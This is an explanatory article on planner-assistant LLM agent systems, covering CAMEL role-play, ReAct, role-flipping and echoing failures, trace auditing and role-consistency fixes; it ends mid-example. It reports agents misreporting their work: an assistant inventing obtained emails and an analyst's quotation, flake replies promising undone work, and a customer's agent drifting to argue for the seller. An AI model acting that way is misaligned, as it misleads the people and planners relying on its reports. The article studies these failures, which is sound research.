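# Planner and assistant agents in role-play: how they divide a task, where they fail, and why their histories are hard to audit

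## Agents, roles and histories: the background

In a planner-assistant system, one language-model agent decides what to do next and another does it. Each agent usually gets its role from a written prompt, which instructs it either to plan and give instructions or to follow them and report back. Researchers have built such pairs since 2023, when the CAMEL project set two chat models to role-play a user and an assistant. Microsoft's Magentic-One later put one planner in charge of several specialised assistants. Fixing a bug in a large program, or answering a question that takes thirty web pages, requires both keeping track of the goal and handling the detail, and it seems natural to give these jobs to separate agents. How well this works depends a good deal on what text each agent has available when it acts, and on how a language model takes in that text.

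### From prompt to tool call

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and produces more text in response. Bolin (2026) describes this process in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Software first converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, typically short words or fragments of longer ones. The model then generates new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text.

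The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one such call, including output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Most of Anthropic's current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and older ones have 200,000, which is about 500 pages of text according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the standing instructions, every earlier message, the descriptions of the available tools, any images and documents, and the model's own reasoning and answer all count toward this limit. The same page also says that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect called context rot.

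A model on its own can only write text. To search the web or run a program, it needs to make a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Other software then runs the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an exchange in which the developer's program sends the model a message along with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model's output ends in a tool call, for example to a weather tool with the input "Paris". The program runs the tool, gets back "rainy, 57°F", and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's output and the weather result. The model then generates again, and the cycle repeats until its output contains no tool call. The model receives the tool's description and the text it returns, but never its code. Anthropic runs this cycle on its own servers for some tools, such as web search, so several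 searches can take place before the developer's program receives a response.

Engineers call the program around the model a harness or scaffold. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say the harness includes the control loop, the software that executes tools, the handling of stored information and the logic for retrying after an error. They report a recurring finding that the harness, more often than the model, limits the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

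### The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop got its best-known form from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They begin from a standard description of an agent in an environment. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context is everything so far:

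$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

ReAct adds the set of all texts $L$ to the set of possible actions $A$, so the agent chooses from $\hat{A} = A \cup L$. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is a thought, which extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$ but doesn't change the environment or return an observation. A thought can break a goal into parts, pick a fact out of a search result or revise a plan that isn't working. A single agent therefore already plans, by writing text for its own next step.

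For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions: search Wikipedia for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. On a question that needs two articles, the model might write a thought about which name to search for, run the search, get five sentences back, write a thought that picks out a date from them, search again, and answer.

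The gains on such questions were modest. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct correctly answered 27.4% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several articles, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without search. On Fever, a fact-checking set, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% and 56.3% respectively. The researchers also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and for none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

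*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success on sequential tasks. It attributes the performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed little. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, also hurt performance. These results are a serious objection to the claim that writing out thoughts makes a model plan better. The loop is still necessary when a model needs a fact from outside, because the model has to request the fact and read the answer.

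*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) points out that coding tools reassemble the whole context for every call, and that no state persists on the model's side between calls. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first output contains some reasoning and a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and sends a second request, whose prompt repeats the first one exactly and then adds the reasoning, the command and the text of the file. If Codex left out the file's text, the model would be in the same position as if nobody had opened the file.

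*The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) expresses the same point as $x_t = C(s_t)$, where a template $C$ converts the record $s_t$ of all past actions and responses into the single text $x_t$ that the model receives. In the ordinary version of the loop, $s_t$ only grows.

An agent's history is the text it receives at a given step, which need not be an accurate record of the past. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation each time and adds that they can write earlier assistant turns themselves instead of using Claude's output. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while so that developers don't have to resend it.) The model has no separate memory to compare the history with, so if the harness inserts a sentence that the model never produced, the next output still builds on it.

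### Planner, assistant, orchestrator

A planner is an agent that decides the next step and gives the instruction. An assistant, also called an executor, carries out the instruction and reports back. An orchestrator is a planner that directs several specialised assistants and tracks their progress. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe this arrangement in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a star with a central coordinator.

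Each agent in such a system normally has its own history. The planner's instruction goes into the assistant's history where a person's message would otherwise go, and the assistant's report goes into the planner's history. These messages can contain only a small part of what either agent has read. In the systems Anthropic's engineers describe, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent then chooses the next step without seeing the pages behind that summary.

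Dividing a task between a planner and an assistant is an older idea than language models. In the early 1990s, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets subgoals for workers and rewards them for reaching them, even when this doesn't serve the larger goal. These workers learn their roles by trial and error from a numerical reward, whereas a language-model assistant is given its role in a paragraph of instructions. Writing instructions is far quicker than training, but it gives much less assurance that the assistant will follow them.

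The phrase "planner and assistant" covers several different arrangements, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the others:

- Two prompts on one model. The planner and the assistant are the same trained network, called with different instructions and different histories. All that separates them is text, so a gap in the model's knowledge is likely to show up on both sides.
- Two different models. A strong model may plan while a cheaper one executes. Now the agents differ in ability as well, and the planner can ask for something that the assistant is unable to do.
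- One agent that writes itself a plan. Codex has a tool, `update_plan`, through which the model records a list of steps. The plan lands in the same history as everything else, and no second agent reads it.

A single agent that plans its own work loses nothing in a handover, because whatever led to the plan is still in its history, at least until the harness trims something. With two agents, the planner's instruction has to include everything the assistant needs. This is true even when both run on the same model, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the planner's calls don't appear in the assistant's history.

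Single-agent and multi-agent systems can still be treated alike for some purposes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find the cause of a failed run, attributes failures to "functional components", which may be separate agents or the planning and tool-use modules of a single agent. This allows it to compare Magentic-One, which has a fixed set of agents, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, with SWE-Agent, a single programming agent.

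### The history and the trace

An auditor investigating why a run failed works from a trace, the record that software kept of the run, because they cannot inspect the agent's history directly. The trace may omit parts of that history or include material that was never in it.

The trace often holds less. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still under development in spring 2026, advise recording tools to leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default. The stated reasons, that such text is bulky and often contains personal data, are reasonable enough. Developers can switch the recording on, or store the text elsewhere and keep a reference to it. But with the defaults, an auditor may see only which model ran, how many tokens went in and out and which tool it called, but none of the text.

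A trace that keeps the outputs and drops the inputs is better and still falls short. Who&When, an earlier collection of failed multi-agent runs, has this form. Chen and colleagues went through its 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. Their own format records each step as

$$o_t = (x_t,\; y_t,\; a(t),\; \mathit{step\_id}_t,\; \mathit{agent\_id}_t),$$

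where $a(t)$ is the component that acted, $y_t$ is its output and $x_t$ is the complete input it received. The term $x_t$ is the history at that step, copied into the trace.

A trace can also contain more than the agent had in its context. Mason's program Pichay sits between a coding tool and the model and cuts old material from each request. It replaces a file that the model read more than four user turns ago with a one-line marker giving the file's name and size. The coding tool's own log still keeps the full conversation. In one long session, the cuts reduced the context from 5,038 to 339 kilobytes, so the log would have held about fifteen times as much text as the model received. An auditor reading such a log could wrongly conclude that the model had a file and ignored it.

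Recording every request as it leaves the developer's machine does not always let an auditor see what the model was given. With some older Claude models, Anthropic's servers delete the model's earlier reasoning from the history even when the developer sends it back. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with something shorter, a process called compaction. The replacement includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of what went before, and the auditor cannot read this item even if the trace contains all of it.

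*Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agent memory, describes a recorder that solves much of the problem. It logs each call to the model and every retraction or rewrite of the history, so an auditor can rebuild the input to any step. When a memory system is built into the harness, the recorder has to work partly from snapshots, so it misses changes made and undone between them.

### The benchmarks

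Most of the evidence on these systems comes from a few standard sets of tasks.

- GAIA asks questions that are simple for people in concept and take reasoning, web browsing and other tools to answer.
- AssistantBench sets time-consuming errands on the open web, such as finding which gyms near a given place hold early classes.
- BrowseComp asks for short facts that are very hard to find online and easy to check once found.
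- WebArena gives the agent working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum, and checks whether it completed a task there.
- Mind2Web collects tasks on real websites together with the clicks and typing by which people completed them.
- ALFWorld is a text-based game set in a household, where the agent has to find and move objects such as a pepper shaker.
- SWE-bench takes reported bugs from real software projects and tests whether the agent's changes to the code fix them.

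Scores on these benchmarks go out of date quickly. When *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 466 questions, people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions, and models have improved a lot since. High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work showing that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data.

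## Role-play between a planner and an assistant

By early 2023, chat models could work through multi-step problems, but a person had to steer them by reading each answer, noticing what was missing and typing the next request. Steering takes some knowledge of the subject, so someone who has never traded shares would have trouble telling a chat model how to build a trading program. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues asked whether a second chat model could do the steering. The planner-assistant form grew out of their design. The steering model, which they call the "AI user" because it takes the person's place, is the planner, and the model that answers it is the assistant.

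### From an idea to a conversation

A person starts a CAMEL session by supplying an idea and assigning a role to each of the two agents. The person doesn't need to know how to carry out the idea. In Li and colleagues' main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the planner plays a stock trader while the assistant plays a Python programmer.

Another model, the task specifier, then turns the idea into a concrete task. Its prompt contains the two roles, a request for a more specific version within a word limit, and the instruction "Be creative and imaginative." For the trading bot, it added that the bot should monitor social media for positive and negative comments about a particular stock and trade on the result. Li and colleagues included this step because chat agents usually need a concrete task, which a non-expert may find hard to write. However, the step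 also lets a model make the largest design decision of the project. The person never mentioned social media, and the session goes ahead without anyone asking whether they wanted it.

Both agents receive the specified task. The planner's first message tells the assistant to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and stock trading. The assistant names three libraries, gives the commands to install them, and ends with "Next request." The planner then tells it to import the libraries, and the assistant writes the code. They continue this way until the planner declares the task done.

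### The loop

Each agent is a language model with a system message, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Li and colleagues write this as

$$A \leftarrow F_1^{P_A}, \qquad U \leftarrow F_2^{P_U},$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the models, $P_A$ is the assistant's prompt and $P_U$ the planner's. $A$ and $U$ are the resulting agents. In the experiments both models were OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, so the agents differed only in their prompts.

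Let $I_t$ be the instruction that the planner gives at step $t$, and $S_t$ the solution that the assistant returns. The history $M_t$ is the set of all instruction-solution pairs so far:

$$M_t = \{(I_0, S_0), \ldots, (I_t, S_t)\}.$$

One round of the conversation then consists of three operations:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}.$$

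The planner reads the history and writes a new instruction. The assistant reads the same history plus that instruction and writes a solution. The instruction and solution are then added to the history. In the trading example, $M_0$ holds the instruction to install the libraries and the assistant's list of commands. The planner uses this to produce $I_1$, the instruction to import the libraries, and the assistant produces $S_1$, the code.

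Both agents read every instruction and every solution, so neither has to rely on a summary of the other's work, unlike the lead agent in many later systems. The drawback is that their history gets longer with every round.

The equations contain no observation from outside the conversation. ReAct's context included an observation $o_t$ at every step, such as five sentences from Wikipedia, whereas in CAMEL one of the two models writes everything after the opening prompts. In the trading example, no software runs the installation commands. The planner can judge whether a step worked, and eventually whether the task is done, only by reading what the assistant wrote.

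The two agents read the same messages under different labels. Developers train chat models on conversations between a "user" and an "assistant", and a model's own output always goes under "assistant". *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) describes how to connect two such models by giving each agent its own earlier messages as the assistant's and its partner's messages as the user's. A CAMEL planner connected this way has instructions to act as the user but writes under the label "assistant", the role its developers trained it to play. Later studies of role failure suggest that this mismatch matters.

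### What each line of the prompts is for

People write prompts only at the start of a session, one each for the task specifier, the assistant and the planner. The assistant and planner then prompt each other. Li and colleagues call this technique inception prompting, after the film about planting an idea in someone's mind. The prompts for the planner and the assistant are nearly symmetrical, and each is worded as if the agent's partner were speaking to it.

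| Instruction in the prompt | Given to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget you are a" Python programmer "and I am a" stock trader | Both, with the roles swapped | Assigns the role and identifies the partner |
| "Never flip roles!", then "Never instruct me!" or "You will always instruct me" | Both | Prevents the assistant from taking control and the planner from obeying it |
| "Never forget our task!", after a statement of the task | Both | Keeps the conversation on the specified task |
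| One instruction at a time | Both | Ties each solution to a single request |
| Decline honestly, with reasons, if the instruction is impossible, immoral, illegal or beyond its ability | Assistant | Prevents harmful, false, illegal or misleading answers |
| Begin with "Solution:" and be specific, with implementations and examples | Assistant | Keeps the format consistent and prevents vague promises |
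| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the conversation moving |
| Write an "Instruction:" and an "Input:", which may be "None" | Planner | Makes the pairs usable as training data |
| Give instructions and don't ask questions | Planner | Keeps the planner in charge |
| Continue until the task is done, then reply only with a fixed end-of-task marker | Planner | Prevents endless thanks and goodbyes |

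Li and colleagues explain most of these lines, but the purposes shown for the task reminder, the single instruction and the ban on questions are inferences from the wording.

The required "Instruction" and "Input" fields reflect the project's second aim of producing training data. Li and colleagues had a model generate 50 assistant roles, 50 planner roles and 10 tasks for each pair, which gave a collection of 25,000 conversations they called AI Society. Fixed labels make it easy to split the conversations into examples of an instruction and a good response, and they let a program check which agent is giving the instructions.

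Some of the prompts' rules are in tension. The assistant must decline what it can't do, but it must also open every reply with "Solution:" until the planner declares the task complete, so even a refusal has to appear under that heading. The planner may not ask questions, so it has no obvious way to clarify an unclear solution and must phrase its doubt as another instruction.

### The critic and the task planner

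Li and colleagues also describe an optional critic, either a model or a person. When an agent produces several candidate messages, the critic picks one or gives feedback. This makes the conversation resemble a tree search, with each candidate message as a possible branch.

The current software keeps this design. According to CAMEL-AI's *RolePlaying*, the documentation for the library's role-play component, the task specifier is on by default and the critic is off. If a developer names the critic "human", a person takes that role. The critic's default criterion is improving performance on the task. Without a critic, the program raises an error if it gets more than one candidate message at a time.

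The library also has a task planner, off by default, which writes a plan before the conversation begins and appends it to the task prompt. With the planner on, the agent that gives the instructions still decides each step, but has a written plan to work from. In the original design, the plan existed only as the sequence of instructions, so nobody could inspect it in advance.

### Four ways the conversation fails

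Li and colleagues found four recurring problems in the conversations they generated.

- Role flipping: the agents swap parts. Typically the assistant starts giving instructions and the planner follows them.
- Repeated instructions: the assistant restates the planner's instruction without carrying it out, though it stays in its role.
- Flake replies: the assistant promises to act, often with a sentence beginning "I will", and does nothing.
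- Endless courtesies: the agents thank each other or say goodbye over and over. Some pairs recognised that they were in a loop and still failed to leave it.

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a conversation from the AI Society data that contains several of these failures. The planner is an accountant and the assistant is an actor who helps with financial reports. The planner tells the assistant to retrieve three months of bank statements. The assistant replies that it will retrieve them and provide them securely, then asks for the next request. It gives the same kind of answer about credit card statements and about entering expenses into the accounting software, but no statements ever appear. The planner then apologises for an error in the earlier messages and asks the assistant to repeat the last instruction, which it does. In its next message the planner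 writes "Solution:" and promises to enter the expenses itself, and the assistant answers "Next request, please."

By this point the roles have flipped and neither agent has done any work. The flake replies came before the flip and plausibly contributed to it. After three promises in a row and no bank statements, the planner had nothing to base its next instruction on.

In another example, the planner plays a social media manager and the assistant plays a zoologist. The planner copies the assistant's previous answer word for word, including its opening, "Based on my expertise", and its closing request for more instructions. The assistant then moves on to the remaining part of the task without an instruction. The role flip did little damage here because the task had named that part from the beginning and the assistant could find it in the history.

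Demanding specific answers doesn't help when the assistant lacks the means to carry out an instruction. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) used CAMEL with an "Intelligent Agent" and a gossip columnist to look for scandals about an invented politician named John. The assistant reported that it had obtained emails and financial records proving bribery. When the planner asked for a quotation from a political analyst, the assistant claimed to have spoken to one and supplied the quotation. Zhuge and colleagues present this as an example of malicious use, but it is also a failure of the planner-assistant arrangement. CAMEL's prompt tells the assistant to decline anything beyond its ability, so an assistant that cannot make phone calls should have declined to interview anyone. An invented result is harder for a planner to deal with than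 a flake reply because it looks like finished work.

Agents in much newer systems have also exchanged endless courtesies. In Project Vend, Anthropic had AI agents run a small shop in its office. In the second phase, it added a chief executive agent to oversee the shopkeeper agent, Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the two spent nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" and "infinite perfection" when they should have been planning sales. The executive also approved Claudius's requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them. A check for swapped labels would not detect this problem, because the executive kept the title of manager while mostly going along with its subordinate.

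### The five stopping rules

Because the agents may never stop by themselves, the software ends a CAMEL session under any of five conditions:

1. The planner gives no instruction for three rounds.
2. The assistant gives the planner an instruction.
3. The planner produces the end-of-task marker.
4. Either agent reaches the model's token limit.
5. The conversation reaches 40 messages.

The first two catch role failures, and the last two cap length and cost. Only the end-of-task marker indicates success, and it records the planner's opinion. The prompt tells the planner not to use the marker until the assistant's answers have solved the task, but no program or person checks that they have. The planner can therefore mark a session about a trading bot as successful even if nobody has run the bot.

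### Does role-play produce better answers?

To test the method, Li and colleagues took 100 tasks from AI Society and 100 from a similar set of coding conversations. For each task, GPT-4 condensed the CAMEL conversation into one solution, which they compared with a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo to the same task. For the AI Society tasks, human participants saw the two answers side by side, without knowing which was which, and voted for one or for a tie.

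| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL preferred | Single reply preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People, 453 responses | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The gap of 66 percentage points among the human voters is too large to be due to chance, but it is much less clear that role-play caused it. A CAMEL conversation could run to 40 messages, so the two agents usually generated far more text than the single reply contained. GPT-4 then wrote the final version, while the single reply was one attempt by gpt-3.5-turbo, a weaker model. The longer process or the stronger model could also have produced the preference.

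Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarize the conversation because it could take in a longer one, and because rewriting removed the telltale "Solution:" and "Next request." But GPT-4 could have rewritten the single replies too, which would have hidden the format equally well and had the same model write both final versions. A stricter test would do this and also let one gpt-3.5-turbo agent extend and correct its own answer over as many calls as the CAMEL pair used. If CAMEL still won, the division into roles would explain the result.

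The votes also reflect how an answer reads. Li and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the programs, because code is hard to assess without running it. Instead, GPT-4 scored the programs and chose between them, so the 76% for code doesn't show that more of CAMEL's programs worked.

The conversations had some value as training data. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters solved 10.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt before fine-tuning on all the project's datasets, and 14.0% after. Those datasets also included single-turn questions and answers in mathematics and science, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of role-play either.

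### How often the roles flipped

Li and colleagues described role flipping, and Das and colleagues later counted it in the AI Society conversations, using the labels that the prompts require. They recorded a flip when a planner's message contained "Solution:" or an assistant's message contained "Instruction:". They did not count a message with both labels as a flip. They classed a message with neither label as an interruption; many of these were apologies or empty praise.

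Roles flipped in 2.94% of the conversations, and interruptions appeared in 26.12%. Among the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also had a flip, which implies a rate of about 1% in the rest. The interruption came first in 88.8% of the conversations that had both. This fits the accountant's conversation, in which the planner apologised before it changed roles. The order doesn't prove that interruptions cause flips, since both may follow from an assistant's confusing answer.

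The roles seem to weaken as a conversation goes on. Das and colleagues rarely found a flip in the first six messages, where a good share would fall if the risk were the same at every message. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole collection, but this could be because longer conversations have more chances for a flip. Flip rates also differed by up to tenfold between planner occupations such as web developer and accountant.

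In every role flip that Das and colleagues found, it was the planner that switched roles, although Li and colleagues had described the assistant taking control. CAMEL's second stopping rule may explain the difference. It ended a session once the assistant gave an instruction, and if CAMEL left out the message containing that instruction, those flips are missing from the data. The true rate would then be higher than 2.94%. The count also misses any assistant that gives orders under the heading "Solution:".

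Role labels can also lead an auditor to find a role flip that never happened. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 36 of the problems in its collection (3.8%) to roles. Most were failures to assign a role properly, but in six the agents ran correctly and the software stored the wrong label. For example, a user of the AutoGen framework found that the chat history recorded messages from the user's agent as the assistant's.

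### Why the planner's part is harder to hold

Developers train chat models to help whoever is writing to them, but a planner must pursue a goal, withhold approval until that goal is met, and leave the work to its partner. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) measured how well ordinary assistant models play a human user when prompted to. They reverted to the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of conversations. Models trained specifically to write as users stayed in role in 91% to 98%, even when the conversation introduced some ambiguity. The gap suggests that assistant training is a main cause of the problem, and that a better-worded prompt may not be enough to overcome it.

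Prompt writers have nevertheless kept adding lines much like CAMEL's. The prompt for the simulated user in *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for tool use, begins "You are no longer an assistant" and soon adds "DO NOT act as if you (User A) are an assistant." According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the dominant way to simulate users for training assistants is to prompt a model to play the user. If these simulators start acting like assistants, the assistants being trained learn from conversations with something that doesn't behave like a user.

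Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, examined the problem in pairs of agents with different interests. One agent acted for a customer and the other for a seller, in car sales, hotel booking or supply procurement. Each had its own tools and private instructions, and they shared only their messages. The researchers tested 22 configurations of the customer's model and ran more than 2,500 conversations. They define echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its own identity and adopts its partner's language or aims. In one example, a customer's agent begins to talk like the hotel and proposes a package, which the hotel's agent accepts.

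Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. The customer's agent echoed more often than the seller's. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data favours the role of a business serving a customer, which would fit the results on simulated users. The first lapse came at turn 7.6 on average, so these roles also tended to fail later on.

Task completion rates did not reveal the problem. About 93% of conversations ended in a transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. A customer's agent that has started to argue for the hotel can still complete a booking, possibly on worse terms for the customer. GPT-4o classified the conversations, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 91.1% of a sample of 150.

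These customers and sellers were bargaining, whereas a planner and an assistant are supposed to share a goal, so the rates may not apply to them. When Shekkizhar and colleagues switched to a medical consultation, where doctor and patient also share a goal, echoing became much rarer. It appeared in 2% of conversations with GPT-5 and 15% to 18% with the Gemini 2.5 models, though Llama 3.1 8B reached 30%. They suspect that the doctor's clear authority helps. Lapses are also harder to define when both sides are meant to share information.

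### Whether newer models still do it

Newer models still drop their roles, but some do so much less than others. In the sales conversations, GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply deals. OpenAI's later models held their roles better, with GPT-4.1 echoing in 5% to 13% of conversations across the three settings and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out about a year after GPT-4o, echoed in 64% to 73%, while the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5%. A model's release date and size are poor guides to how it will behave, so a developer has to test the particular model in the particular role.

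Reasoning before each answer made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not change the rate.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a November 2026 study suggests that agents in at least some systems still depart from their roles. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, tested teams of ten and twelve agents, each with a role such as planner, executor or verifier. When the agents had only role prompts to guide them, an automated judge rated 64% to 73% of turns as consistent with the agent's role. The same teams fixed only about 31% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. That is a low score for late 2026, so the results are probably weak evidence about the strongest models.

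These percentages don't form a trend from the 2.94% in CAMEL's data because the studies counted violations differently. Das and colleagues searched for two fixed labels, Shekkizhar and colleagues had a model look for a change of identity anywhere in a conversation, and Maliha and colleagues judged every turn separately. A study that defines a role more strictly will find more violations.

### Keeping agents in their roles

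The simplest remedy is a stronger prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared a bare statement of the role with longer prompts. The longest told the customer's agent, "You represent the customer's interests only". The longer prompts helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 64% or above with every prompt. They also tried reminding agents of their identity every few turns, but this disrupted the conversation.

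Requiring each message to state the agent's role in a separate field worked better, and echoing fell to about 9% across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This figure shouldn't be compared with the overall averages, because the researchers left out the Gemini models for technical reasons, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate to begin with. In the teams that Maliha and colleagues studied, a role field raised consistency by only about five or six percentage points.

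Training changes behaviour more. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. The chief executive or the chief product officer overstepped its role at least once in ten turns in 46.4% of test cases with Qwen2.5 7B and 43.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning the models on conversations in which both agents had behaved correctly cut these rates to 8.4% and 0.2%.

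Their training objective included a new term for "role clarity". It compares the meaning of agent $i$'s messages with role description $j$, and converts each agent's similarities into shares that add up to one. If $R$ is the table of these shares and $I$ is the identity matrix, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert R - I \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ equals 1 when each agent's messages match only its own role. For two agents whose messages match both roles equally, it equals 0.5.

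Training on good examples, rather than the new term, seems to account for nearly all of the improvement in the agents' behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues used the same examples without the term, overstepping still fell to 10.6% for Qwen and to zero for Llama. Yet Llama's clarity score was only 0.53 without the term, close to the value for two indistinguishable agents, compared with 0.85 with it. The score therefore mostly reflects whether training targeted it.

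Reducing role violations improved the software only slightly. On a separate set of programming tasks, fine-tuning cut overstepping from 81% to 16% for Qwen and from 62% to zero for Llama. A combined measure of how complete, executable and relevant the programs were rose from 0.677 to 0.691 for Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 for Llama. In ChatDev at least, the programs were limited mostly by things other than role violations.

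Maliha and colleagues instead check each message before it enters the shared conversation, which also works for models that a developer can't retrain. Their program represents a proposed message as a vector $z$ and each role as a set of directions in the same space, then calculates a "role-drift energy".

$$E = \alpha D^{\text{out}} + \beta D^{\text{leak}} + \gamma D^{\text{ling}} + \delta D^{\text{logic}}.$$

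$D^{\text{out}}$ is the squared length of the part of $z$ outside the agent's own role, and $D^{\text{leak}}$ is the squared length of the part inside other agents' roles. $D^{\text{ling}}$ penalises kinds of speech the role doesn't permit, such as a verifier giving orders. $D^{\text{logic}}$ counts breaches of a written list of required and forbidden behaviour. The Greek letters are weights. The program uses these checks to guide a rewrite of the message, and tests the new version before releasing it.

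In the twelve-agent team on a benchmark of office workflows, this raised the share of turns consistent with the agent's role from 67.4% to 93.5%, and task success from 59.2% to 76.4%. Each task took about a third longer. Task success rose far more than in ChatDev, perhaps partly because the workflows include permissions and approvals, so an agent can fail a task just by exceeding its authority. Rewriting a message may also improve it in ways unrelated to the agent's role.

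Strict enforcement can cause problems when an agent has good reason to leave its role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) studied models that were given relevant facts and had to argue for or against political statements. A single contradicting fact could make the model on the charitable side give up its role. Mistral Large tended to abandon the role, while Claude Sonnet argued the opposite side. A planner's assistant can face a similar conflict when an instruction rests on a false assumption. Under CAMEL's prompt, the assistant should decline and explain why, which gives the planner something to act on. Maliha and colleagues warn that a badly specified contract may reject valid messages or suppress useful disagreement, so an assistant's contract needs to list refusal as an allowed action.

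## How a planner breaks a task into steps

It helps for an assistant to decline an instruction only if the planner can then change course, and that depends on how the system makes its plan. In CAMEL, the plan was just the series of instructions the planner had given so far. Later systems usually write a plan down, but they differ in when they write it and who may change it.

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller steps, each of which an agent can carry out with its tools. It has four main forms.

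| Form | When the planner makes the plan | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Once, before the first action | Nobody |
| Plan revised after each step | One step at a time, after reading the latest result | The planner, at every step |
| Subgoals handed to workers | Subgoals at the start, smaller steps during the work | The planner changes the subgoals, and each worker chooses its own steps |
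| Several candidate plans compared | Several plans at the start, or several options at each step | A program, a model or a person chooses between the plans or their results |

The survey of long-running agents by Chen and colleagues has examples of each form. In LLM+P (2023), a language model only translates the problem into a formal specification, and a classical planning program works out the steps. ReAct's loop is an example of the second form. Plan-and-Act (2025) trains a planner separately from its executor because language models don't learn to write accurate plans from ordinary training. In Tree of Thoughts (2023), a model writes several partial solutions, evaluates them and backtracks from poor ones. Many systems combine these forms.

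### One question in twelve steps

Suppose someone asks how many litres of drinking water per resident the town of Eastmere lost to leaks in 2024. The town and its figures are invented. Finding the answer takes two web pages, one PDF and a calculation:

1. Search for Eastmere's population in 2024.
2. Open the most promising result.
3. Note the population.
4. Search for the local water company.
5. Open its page of publications.
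6. Find the link to the 2024 annual report.
7. Download the report, which is a PDF.
8. Find the table of water losses.
9. Note the volume lost.
10. Convert it from cubic metres to litres.
11. Divide it by the population.
12. Check the units and write the answer.

The town has 40,000 residents and lost 600,000 cubic metres, so the correct answer is 15,000 litres per resident. The page opened in step 2 loads normally and is accurate, but it describes Eastmere District, a larger area with 120,000 people.

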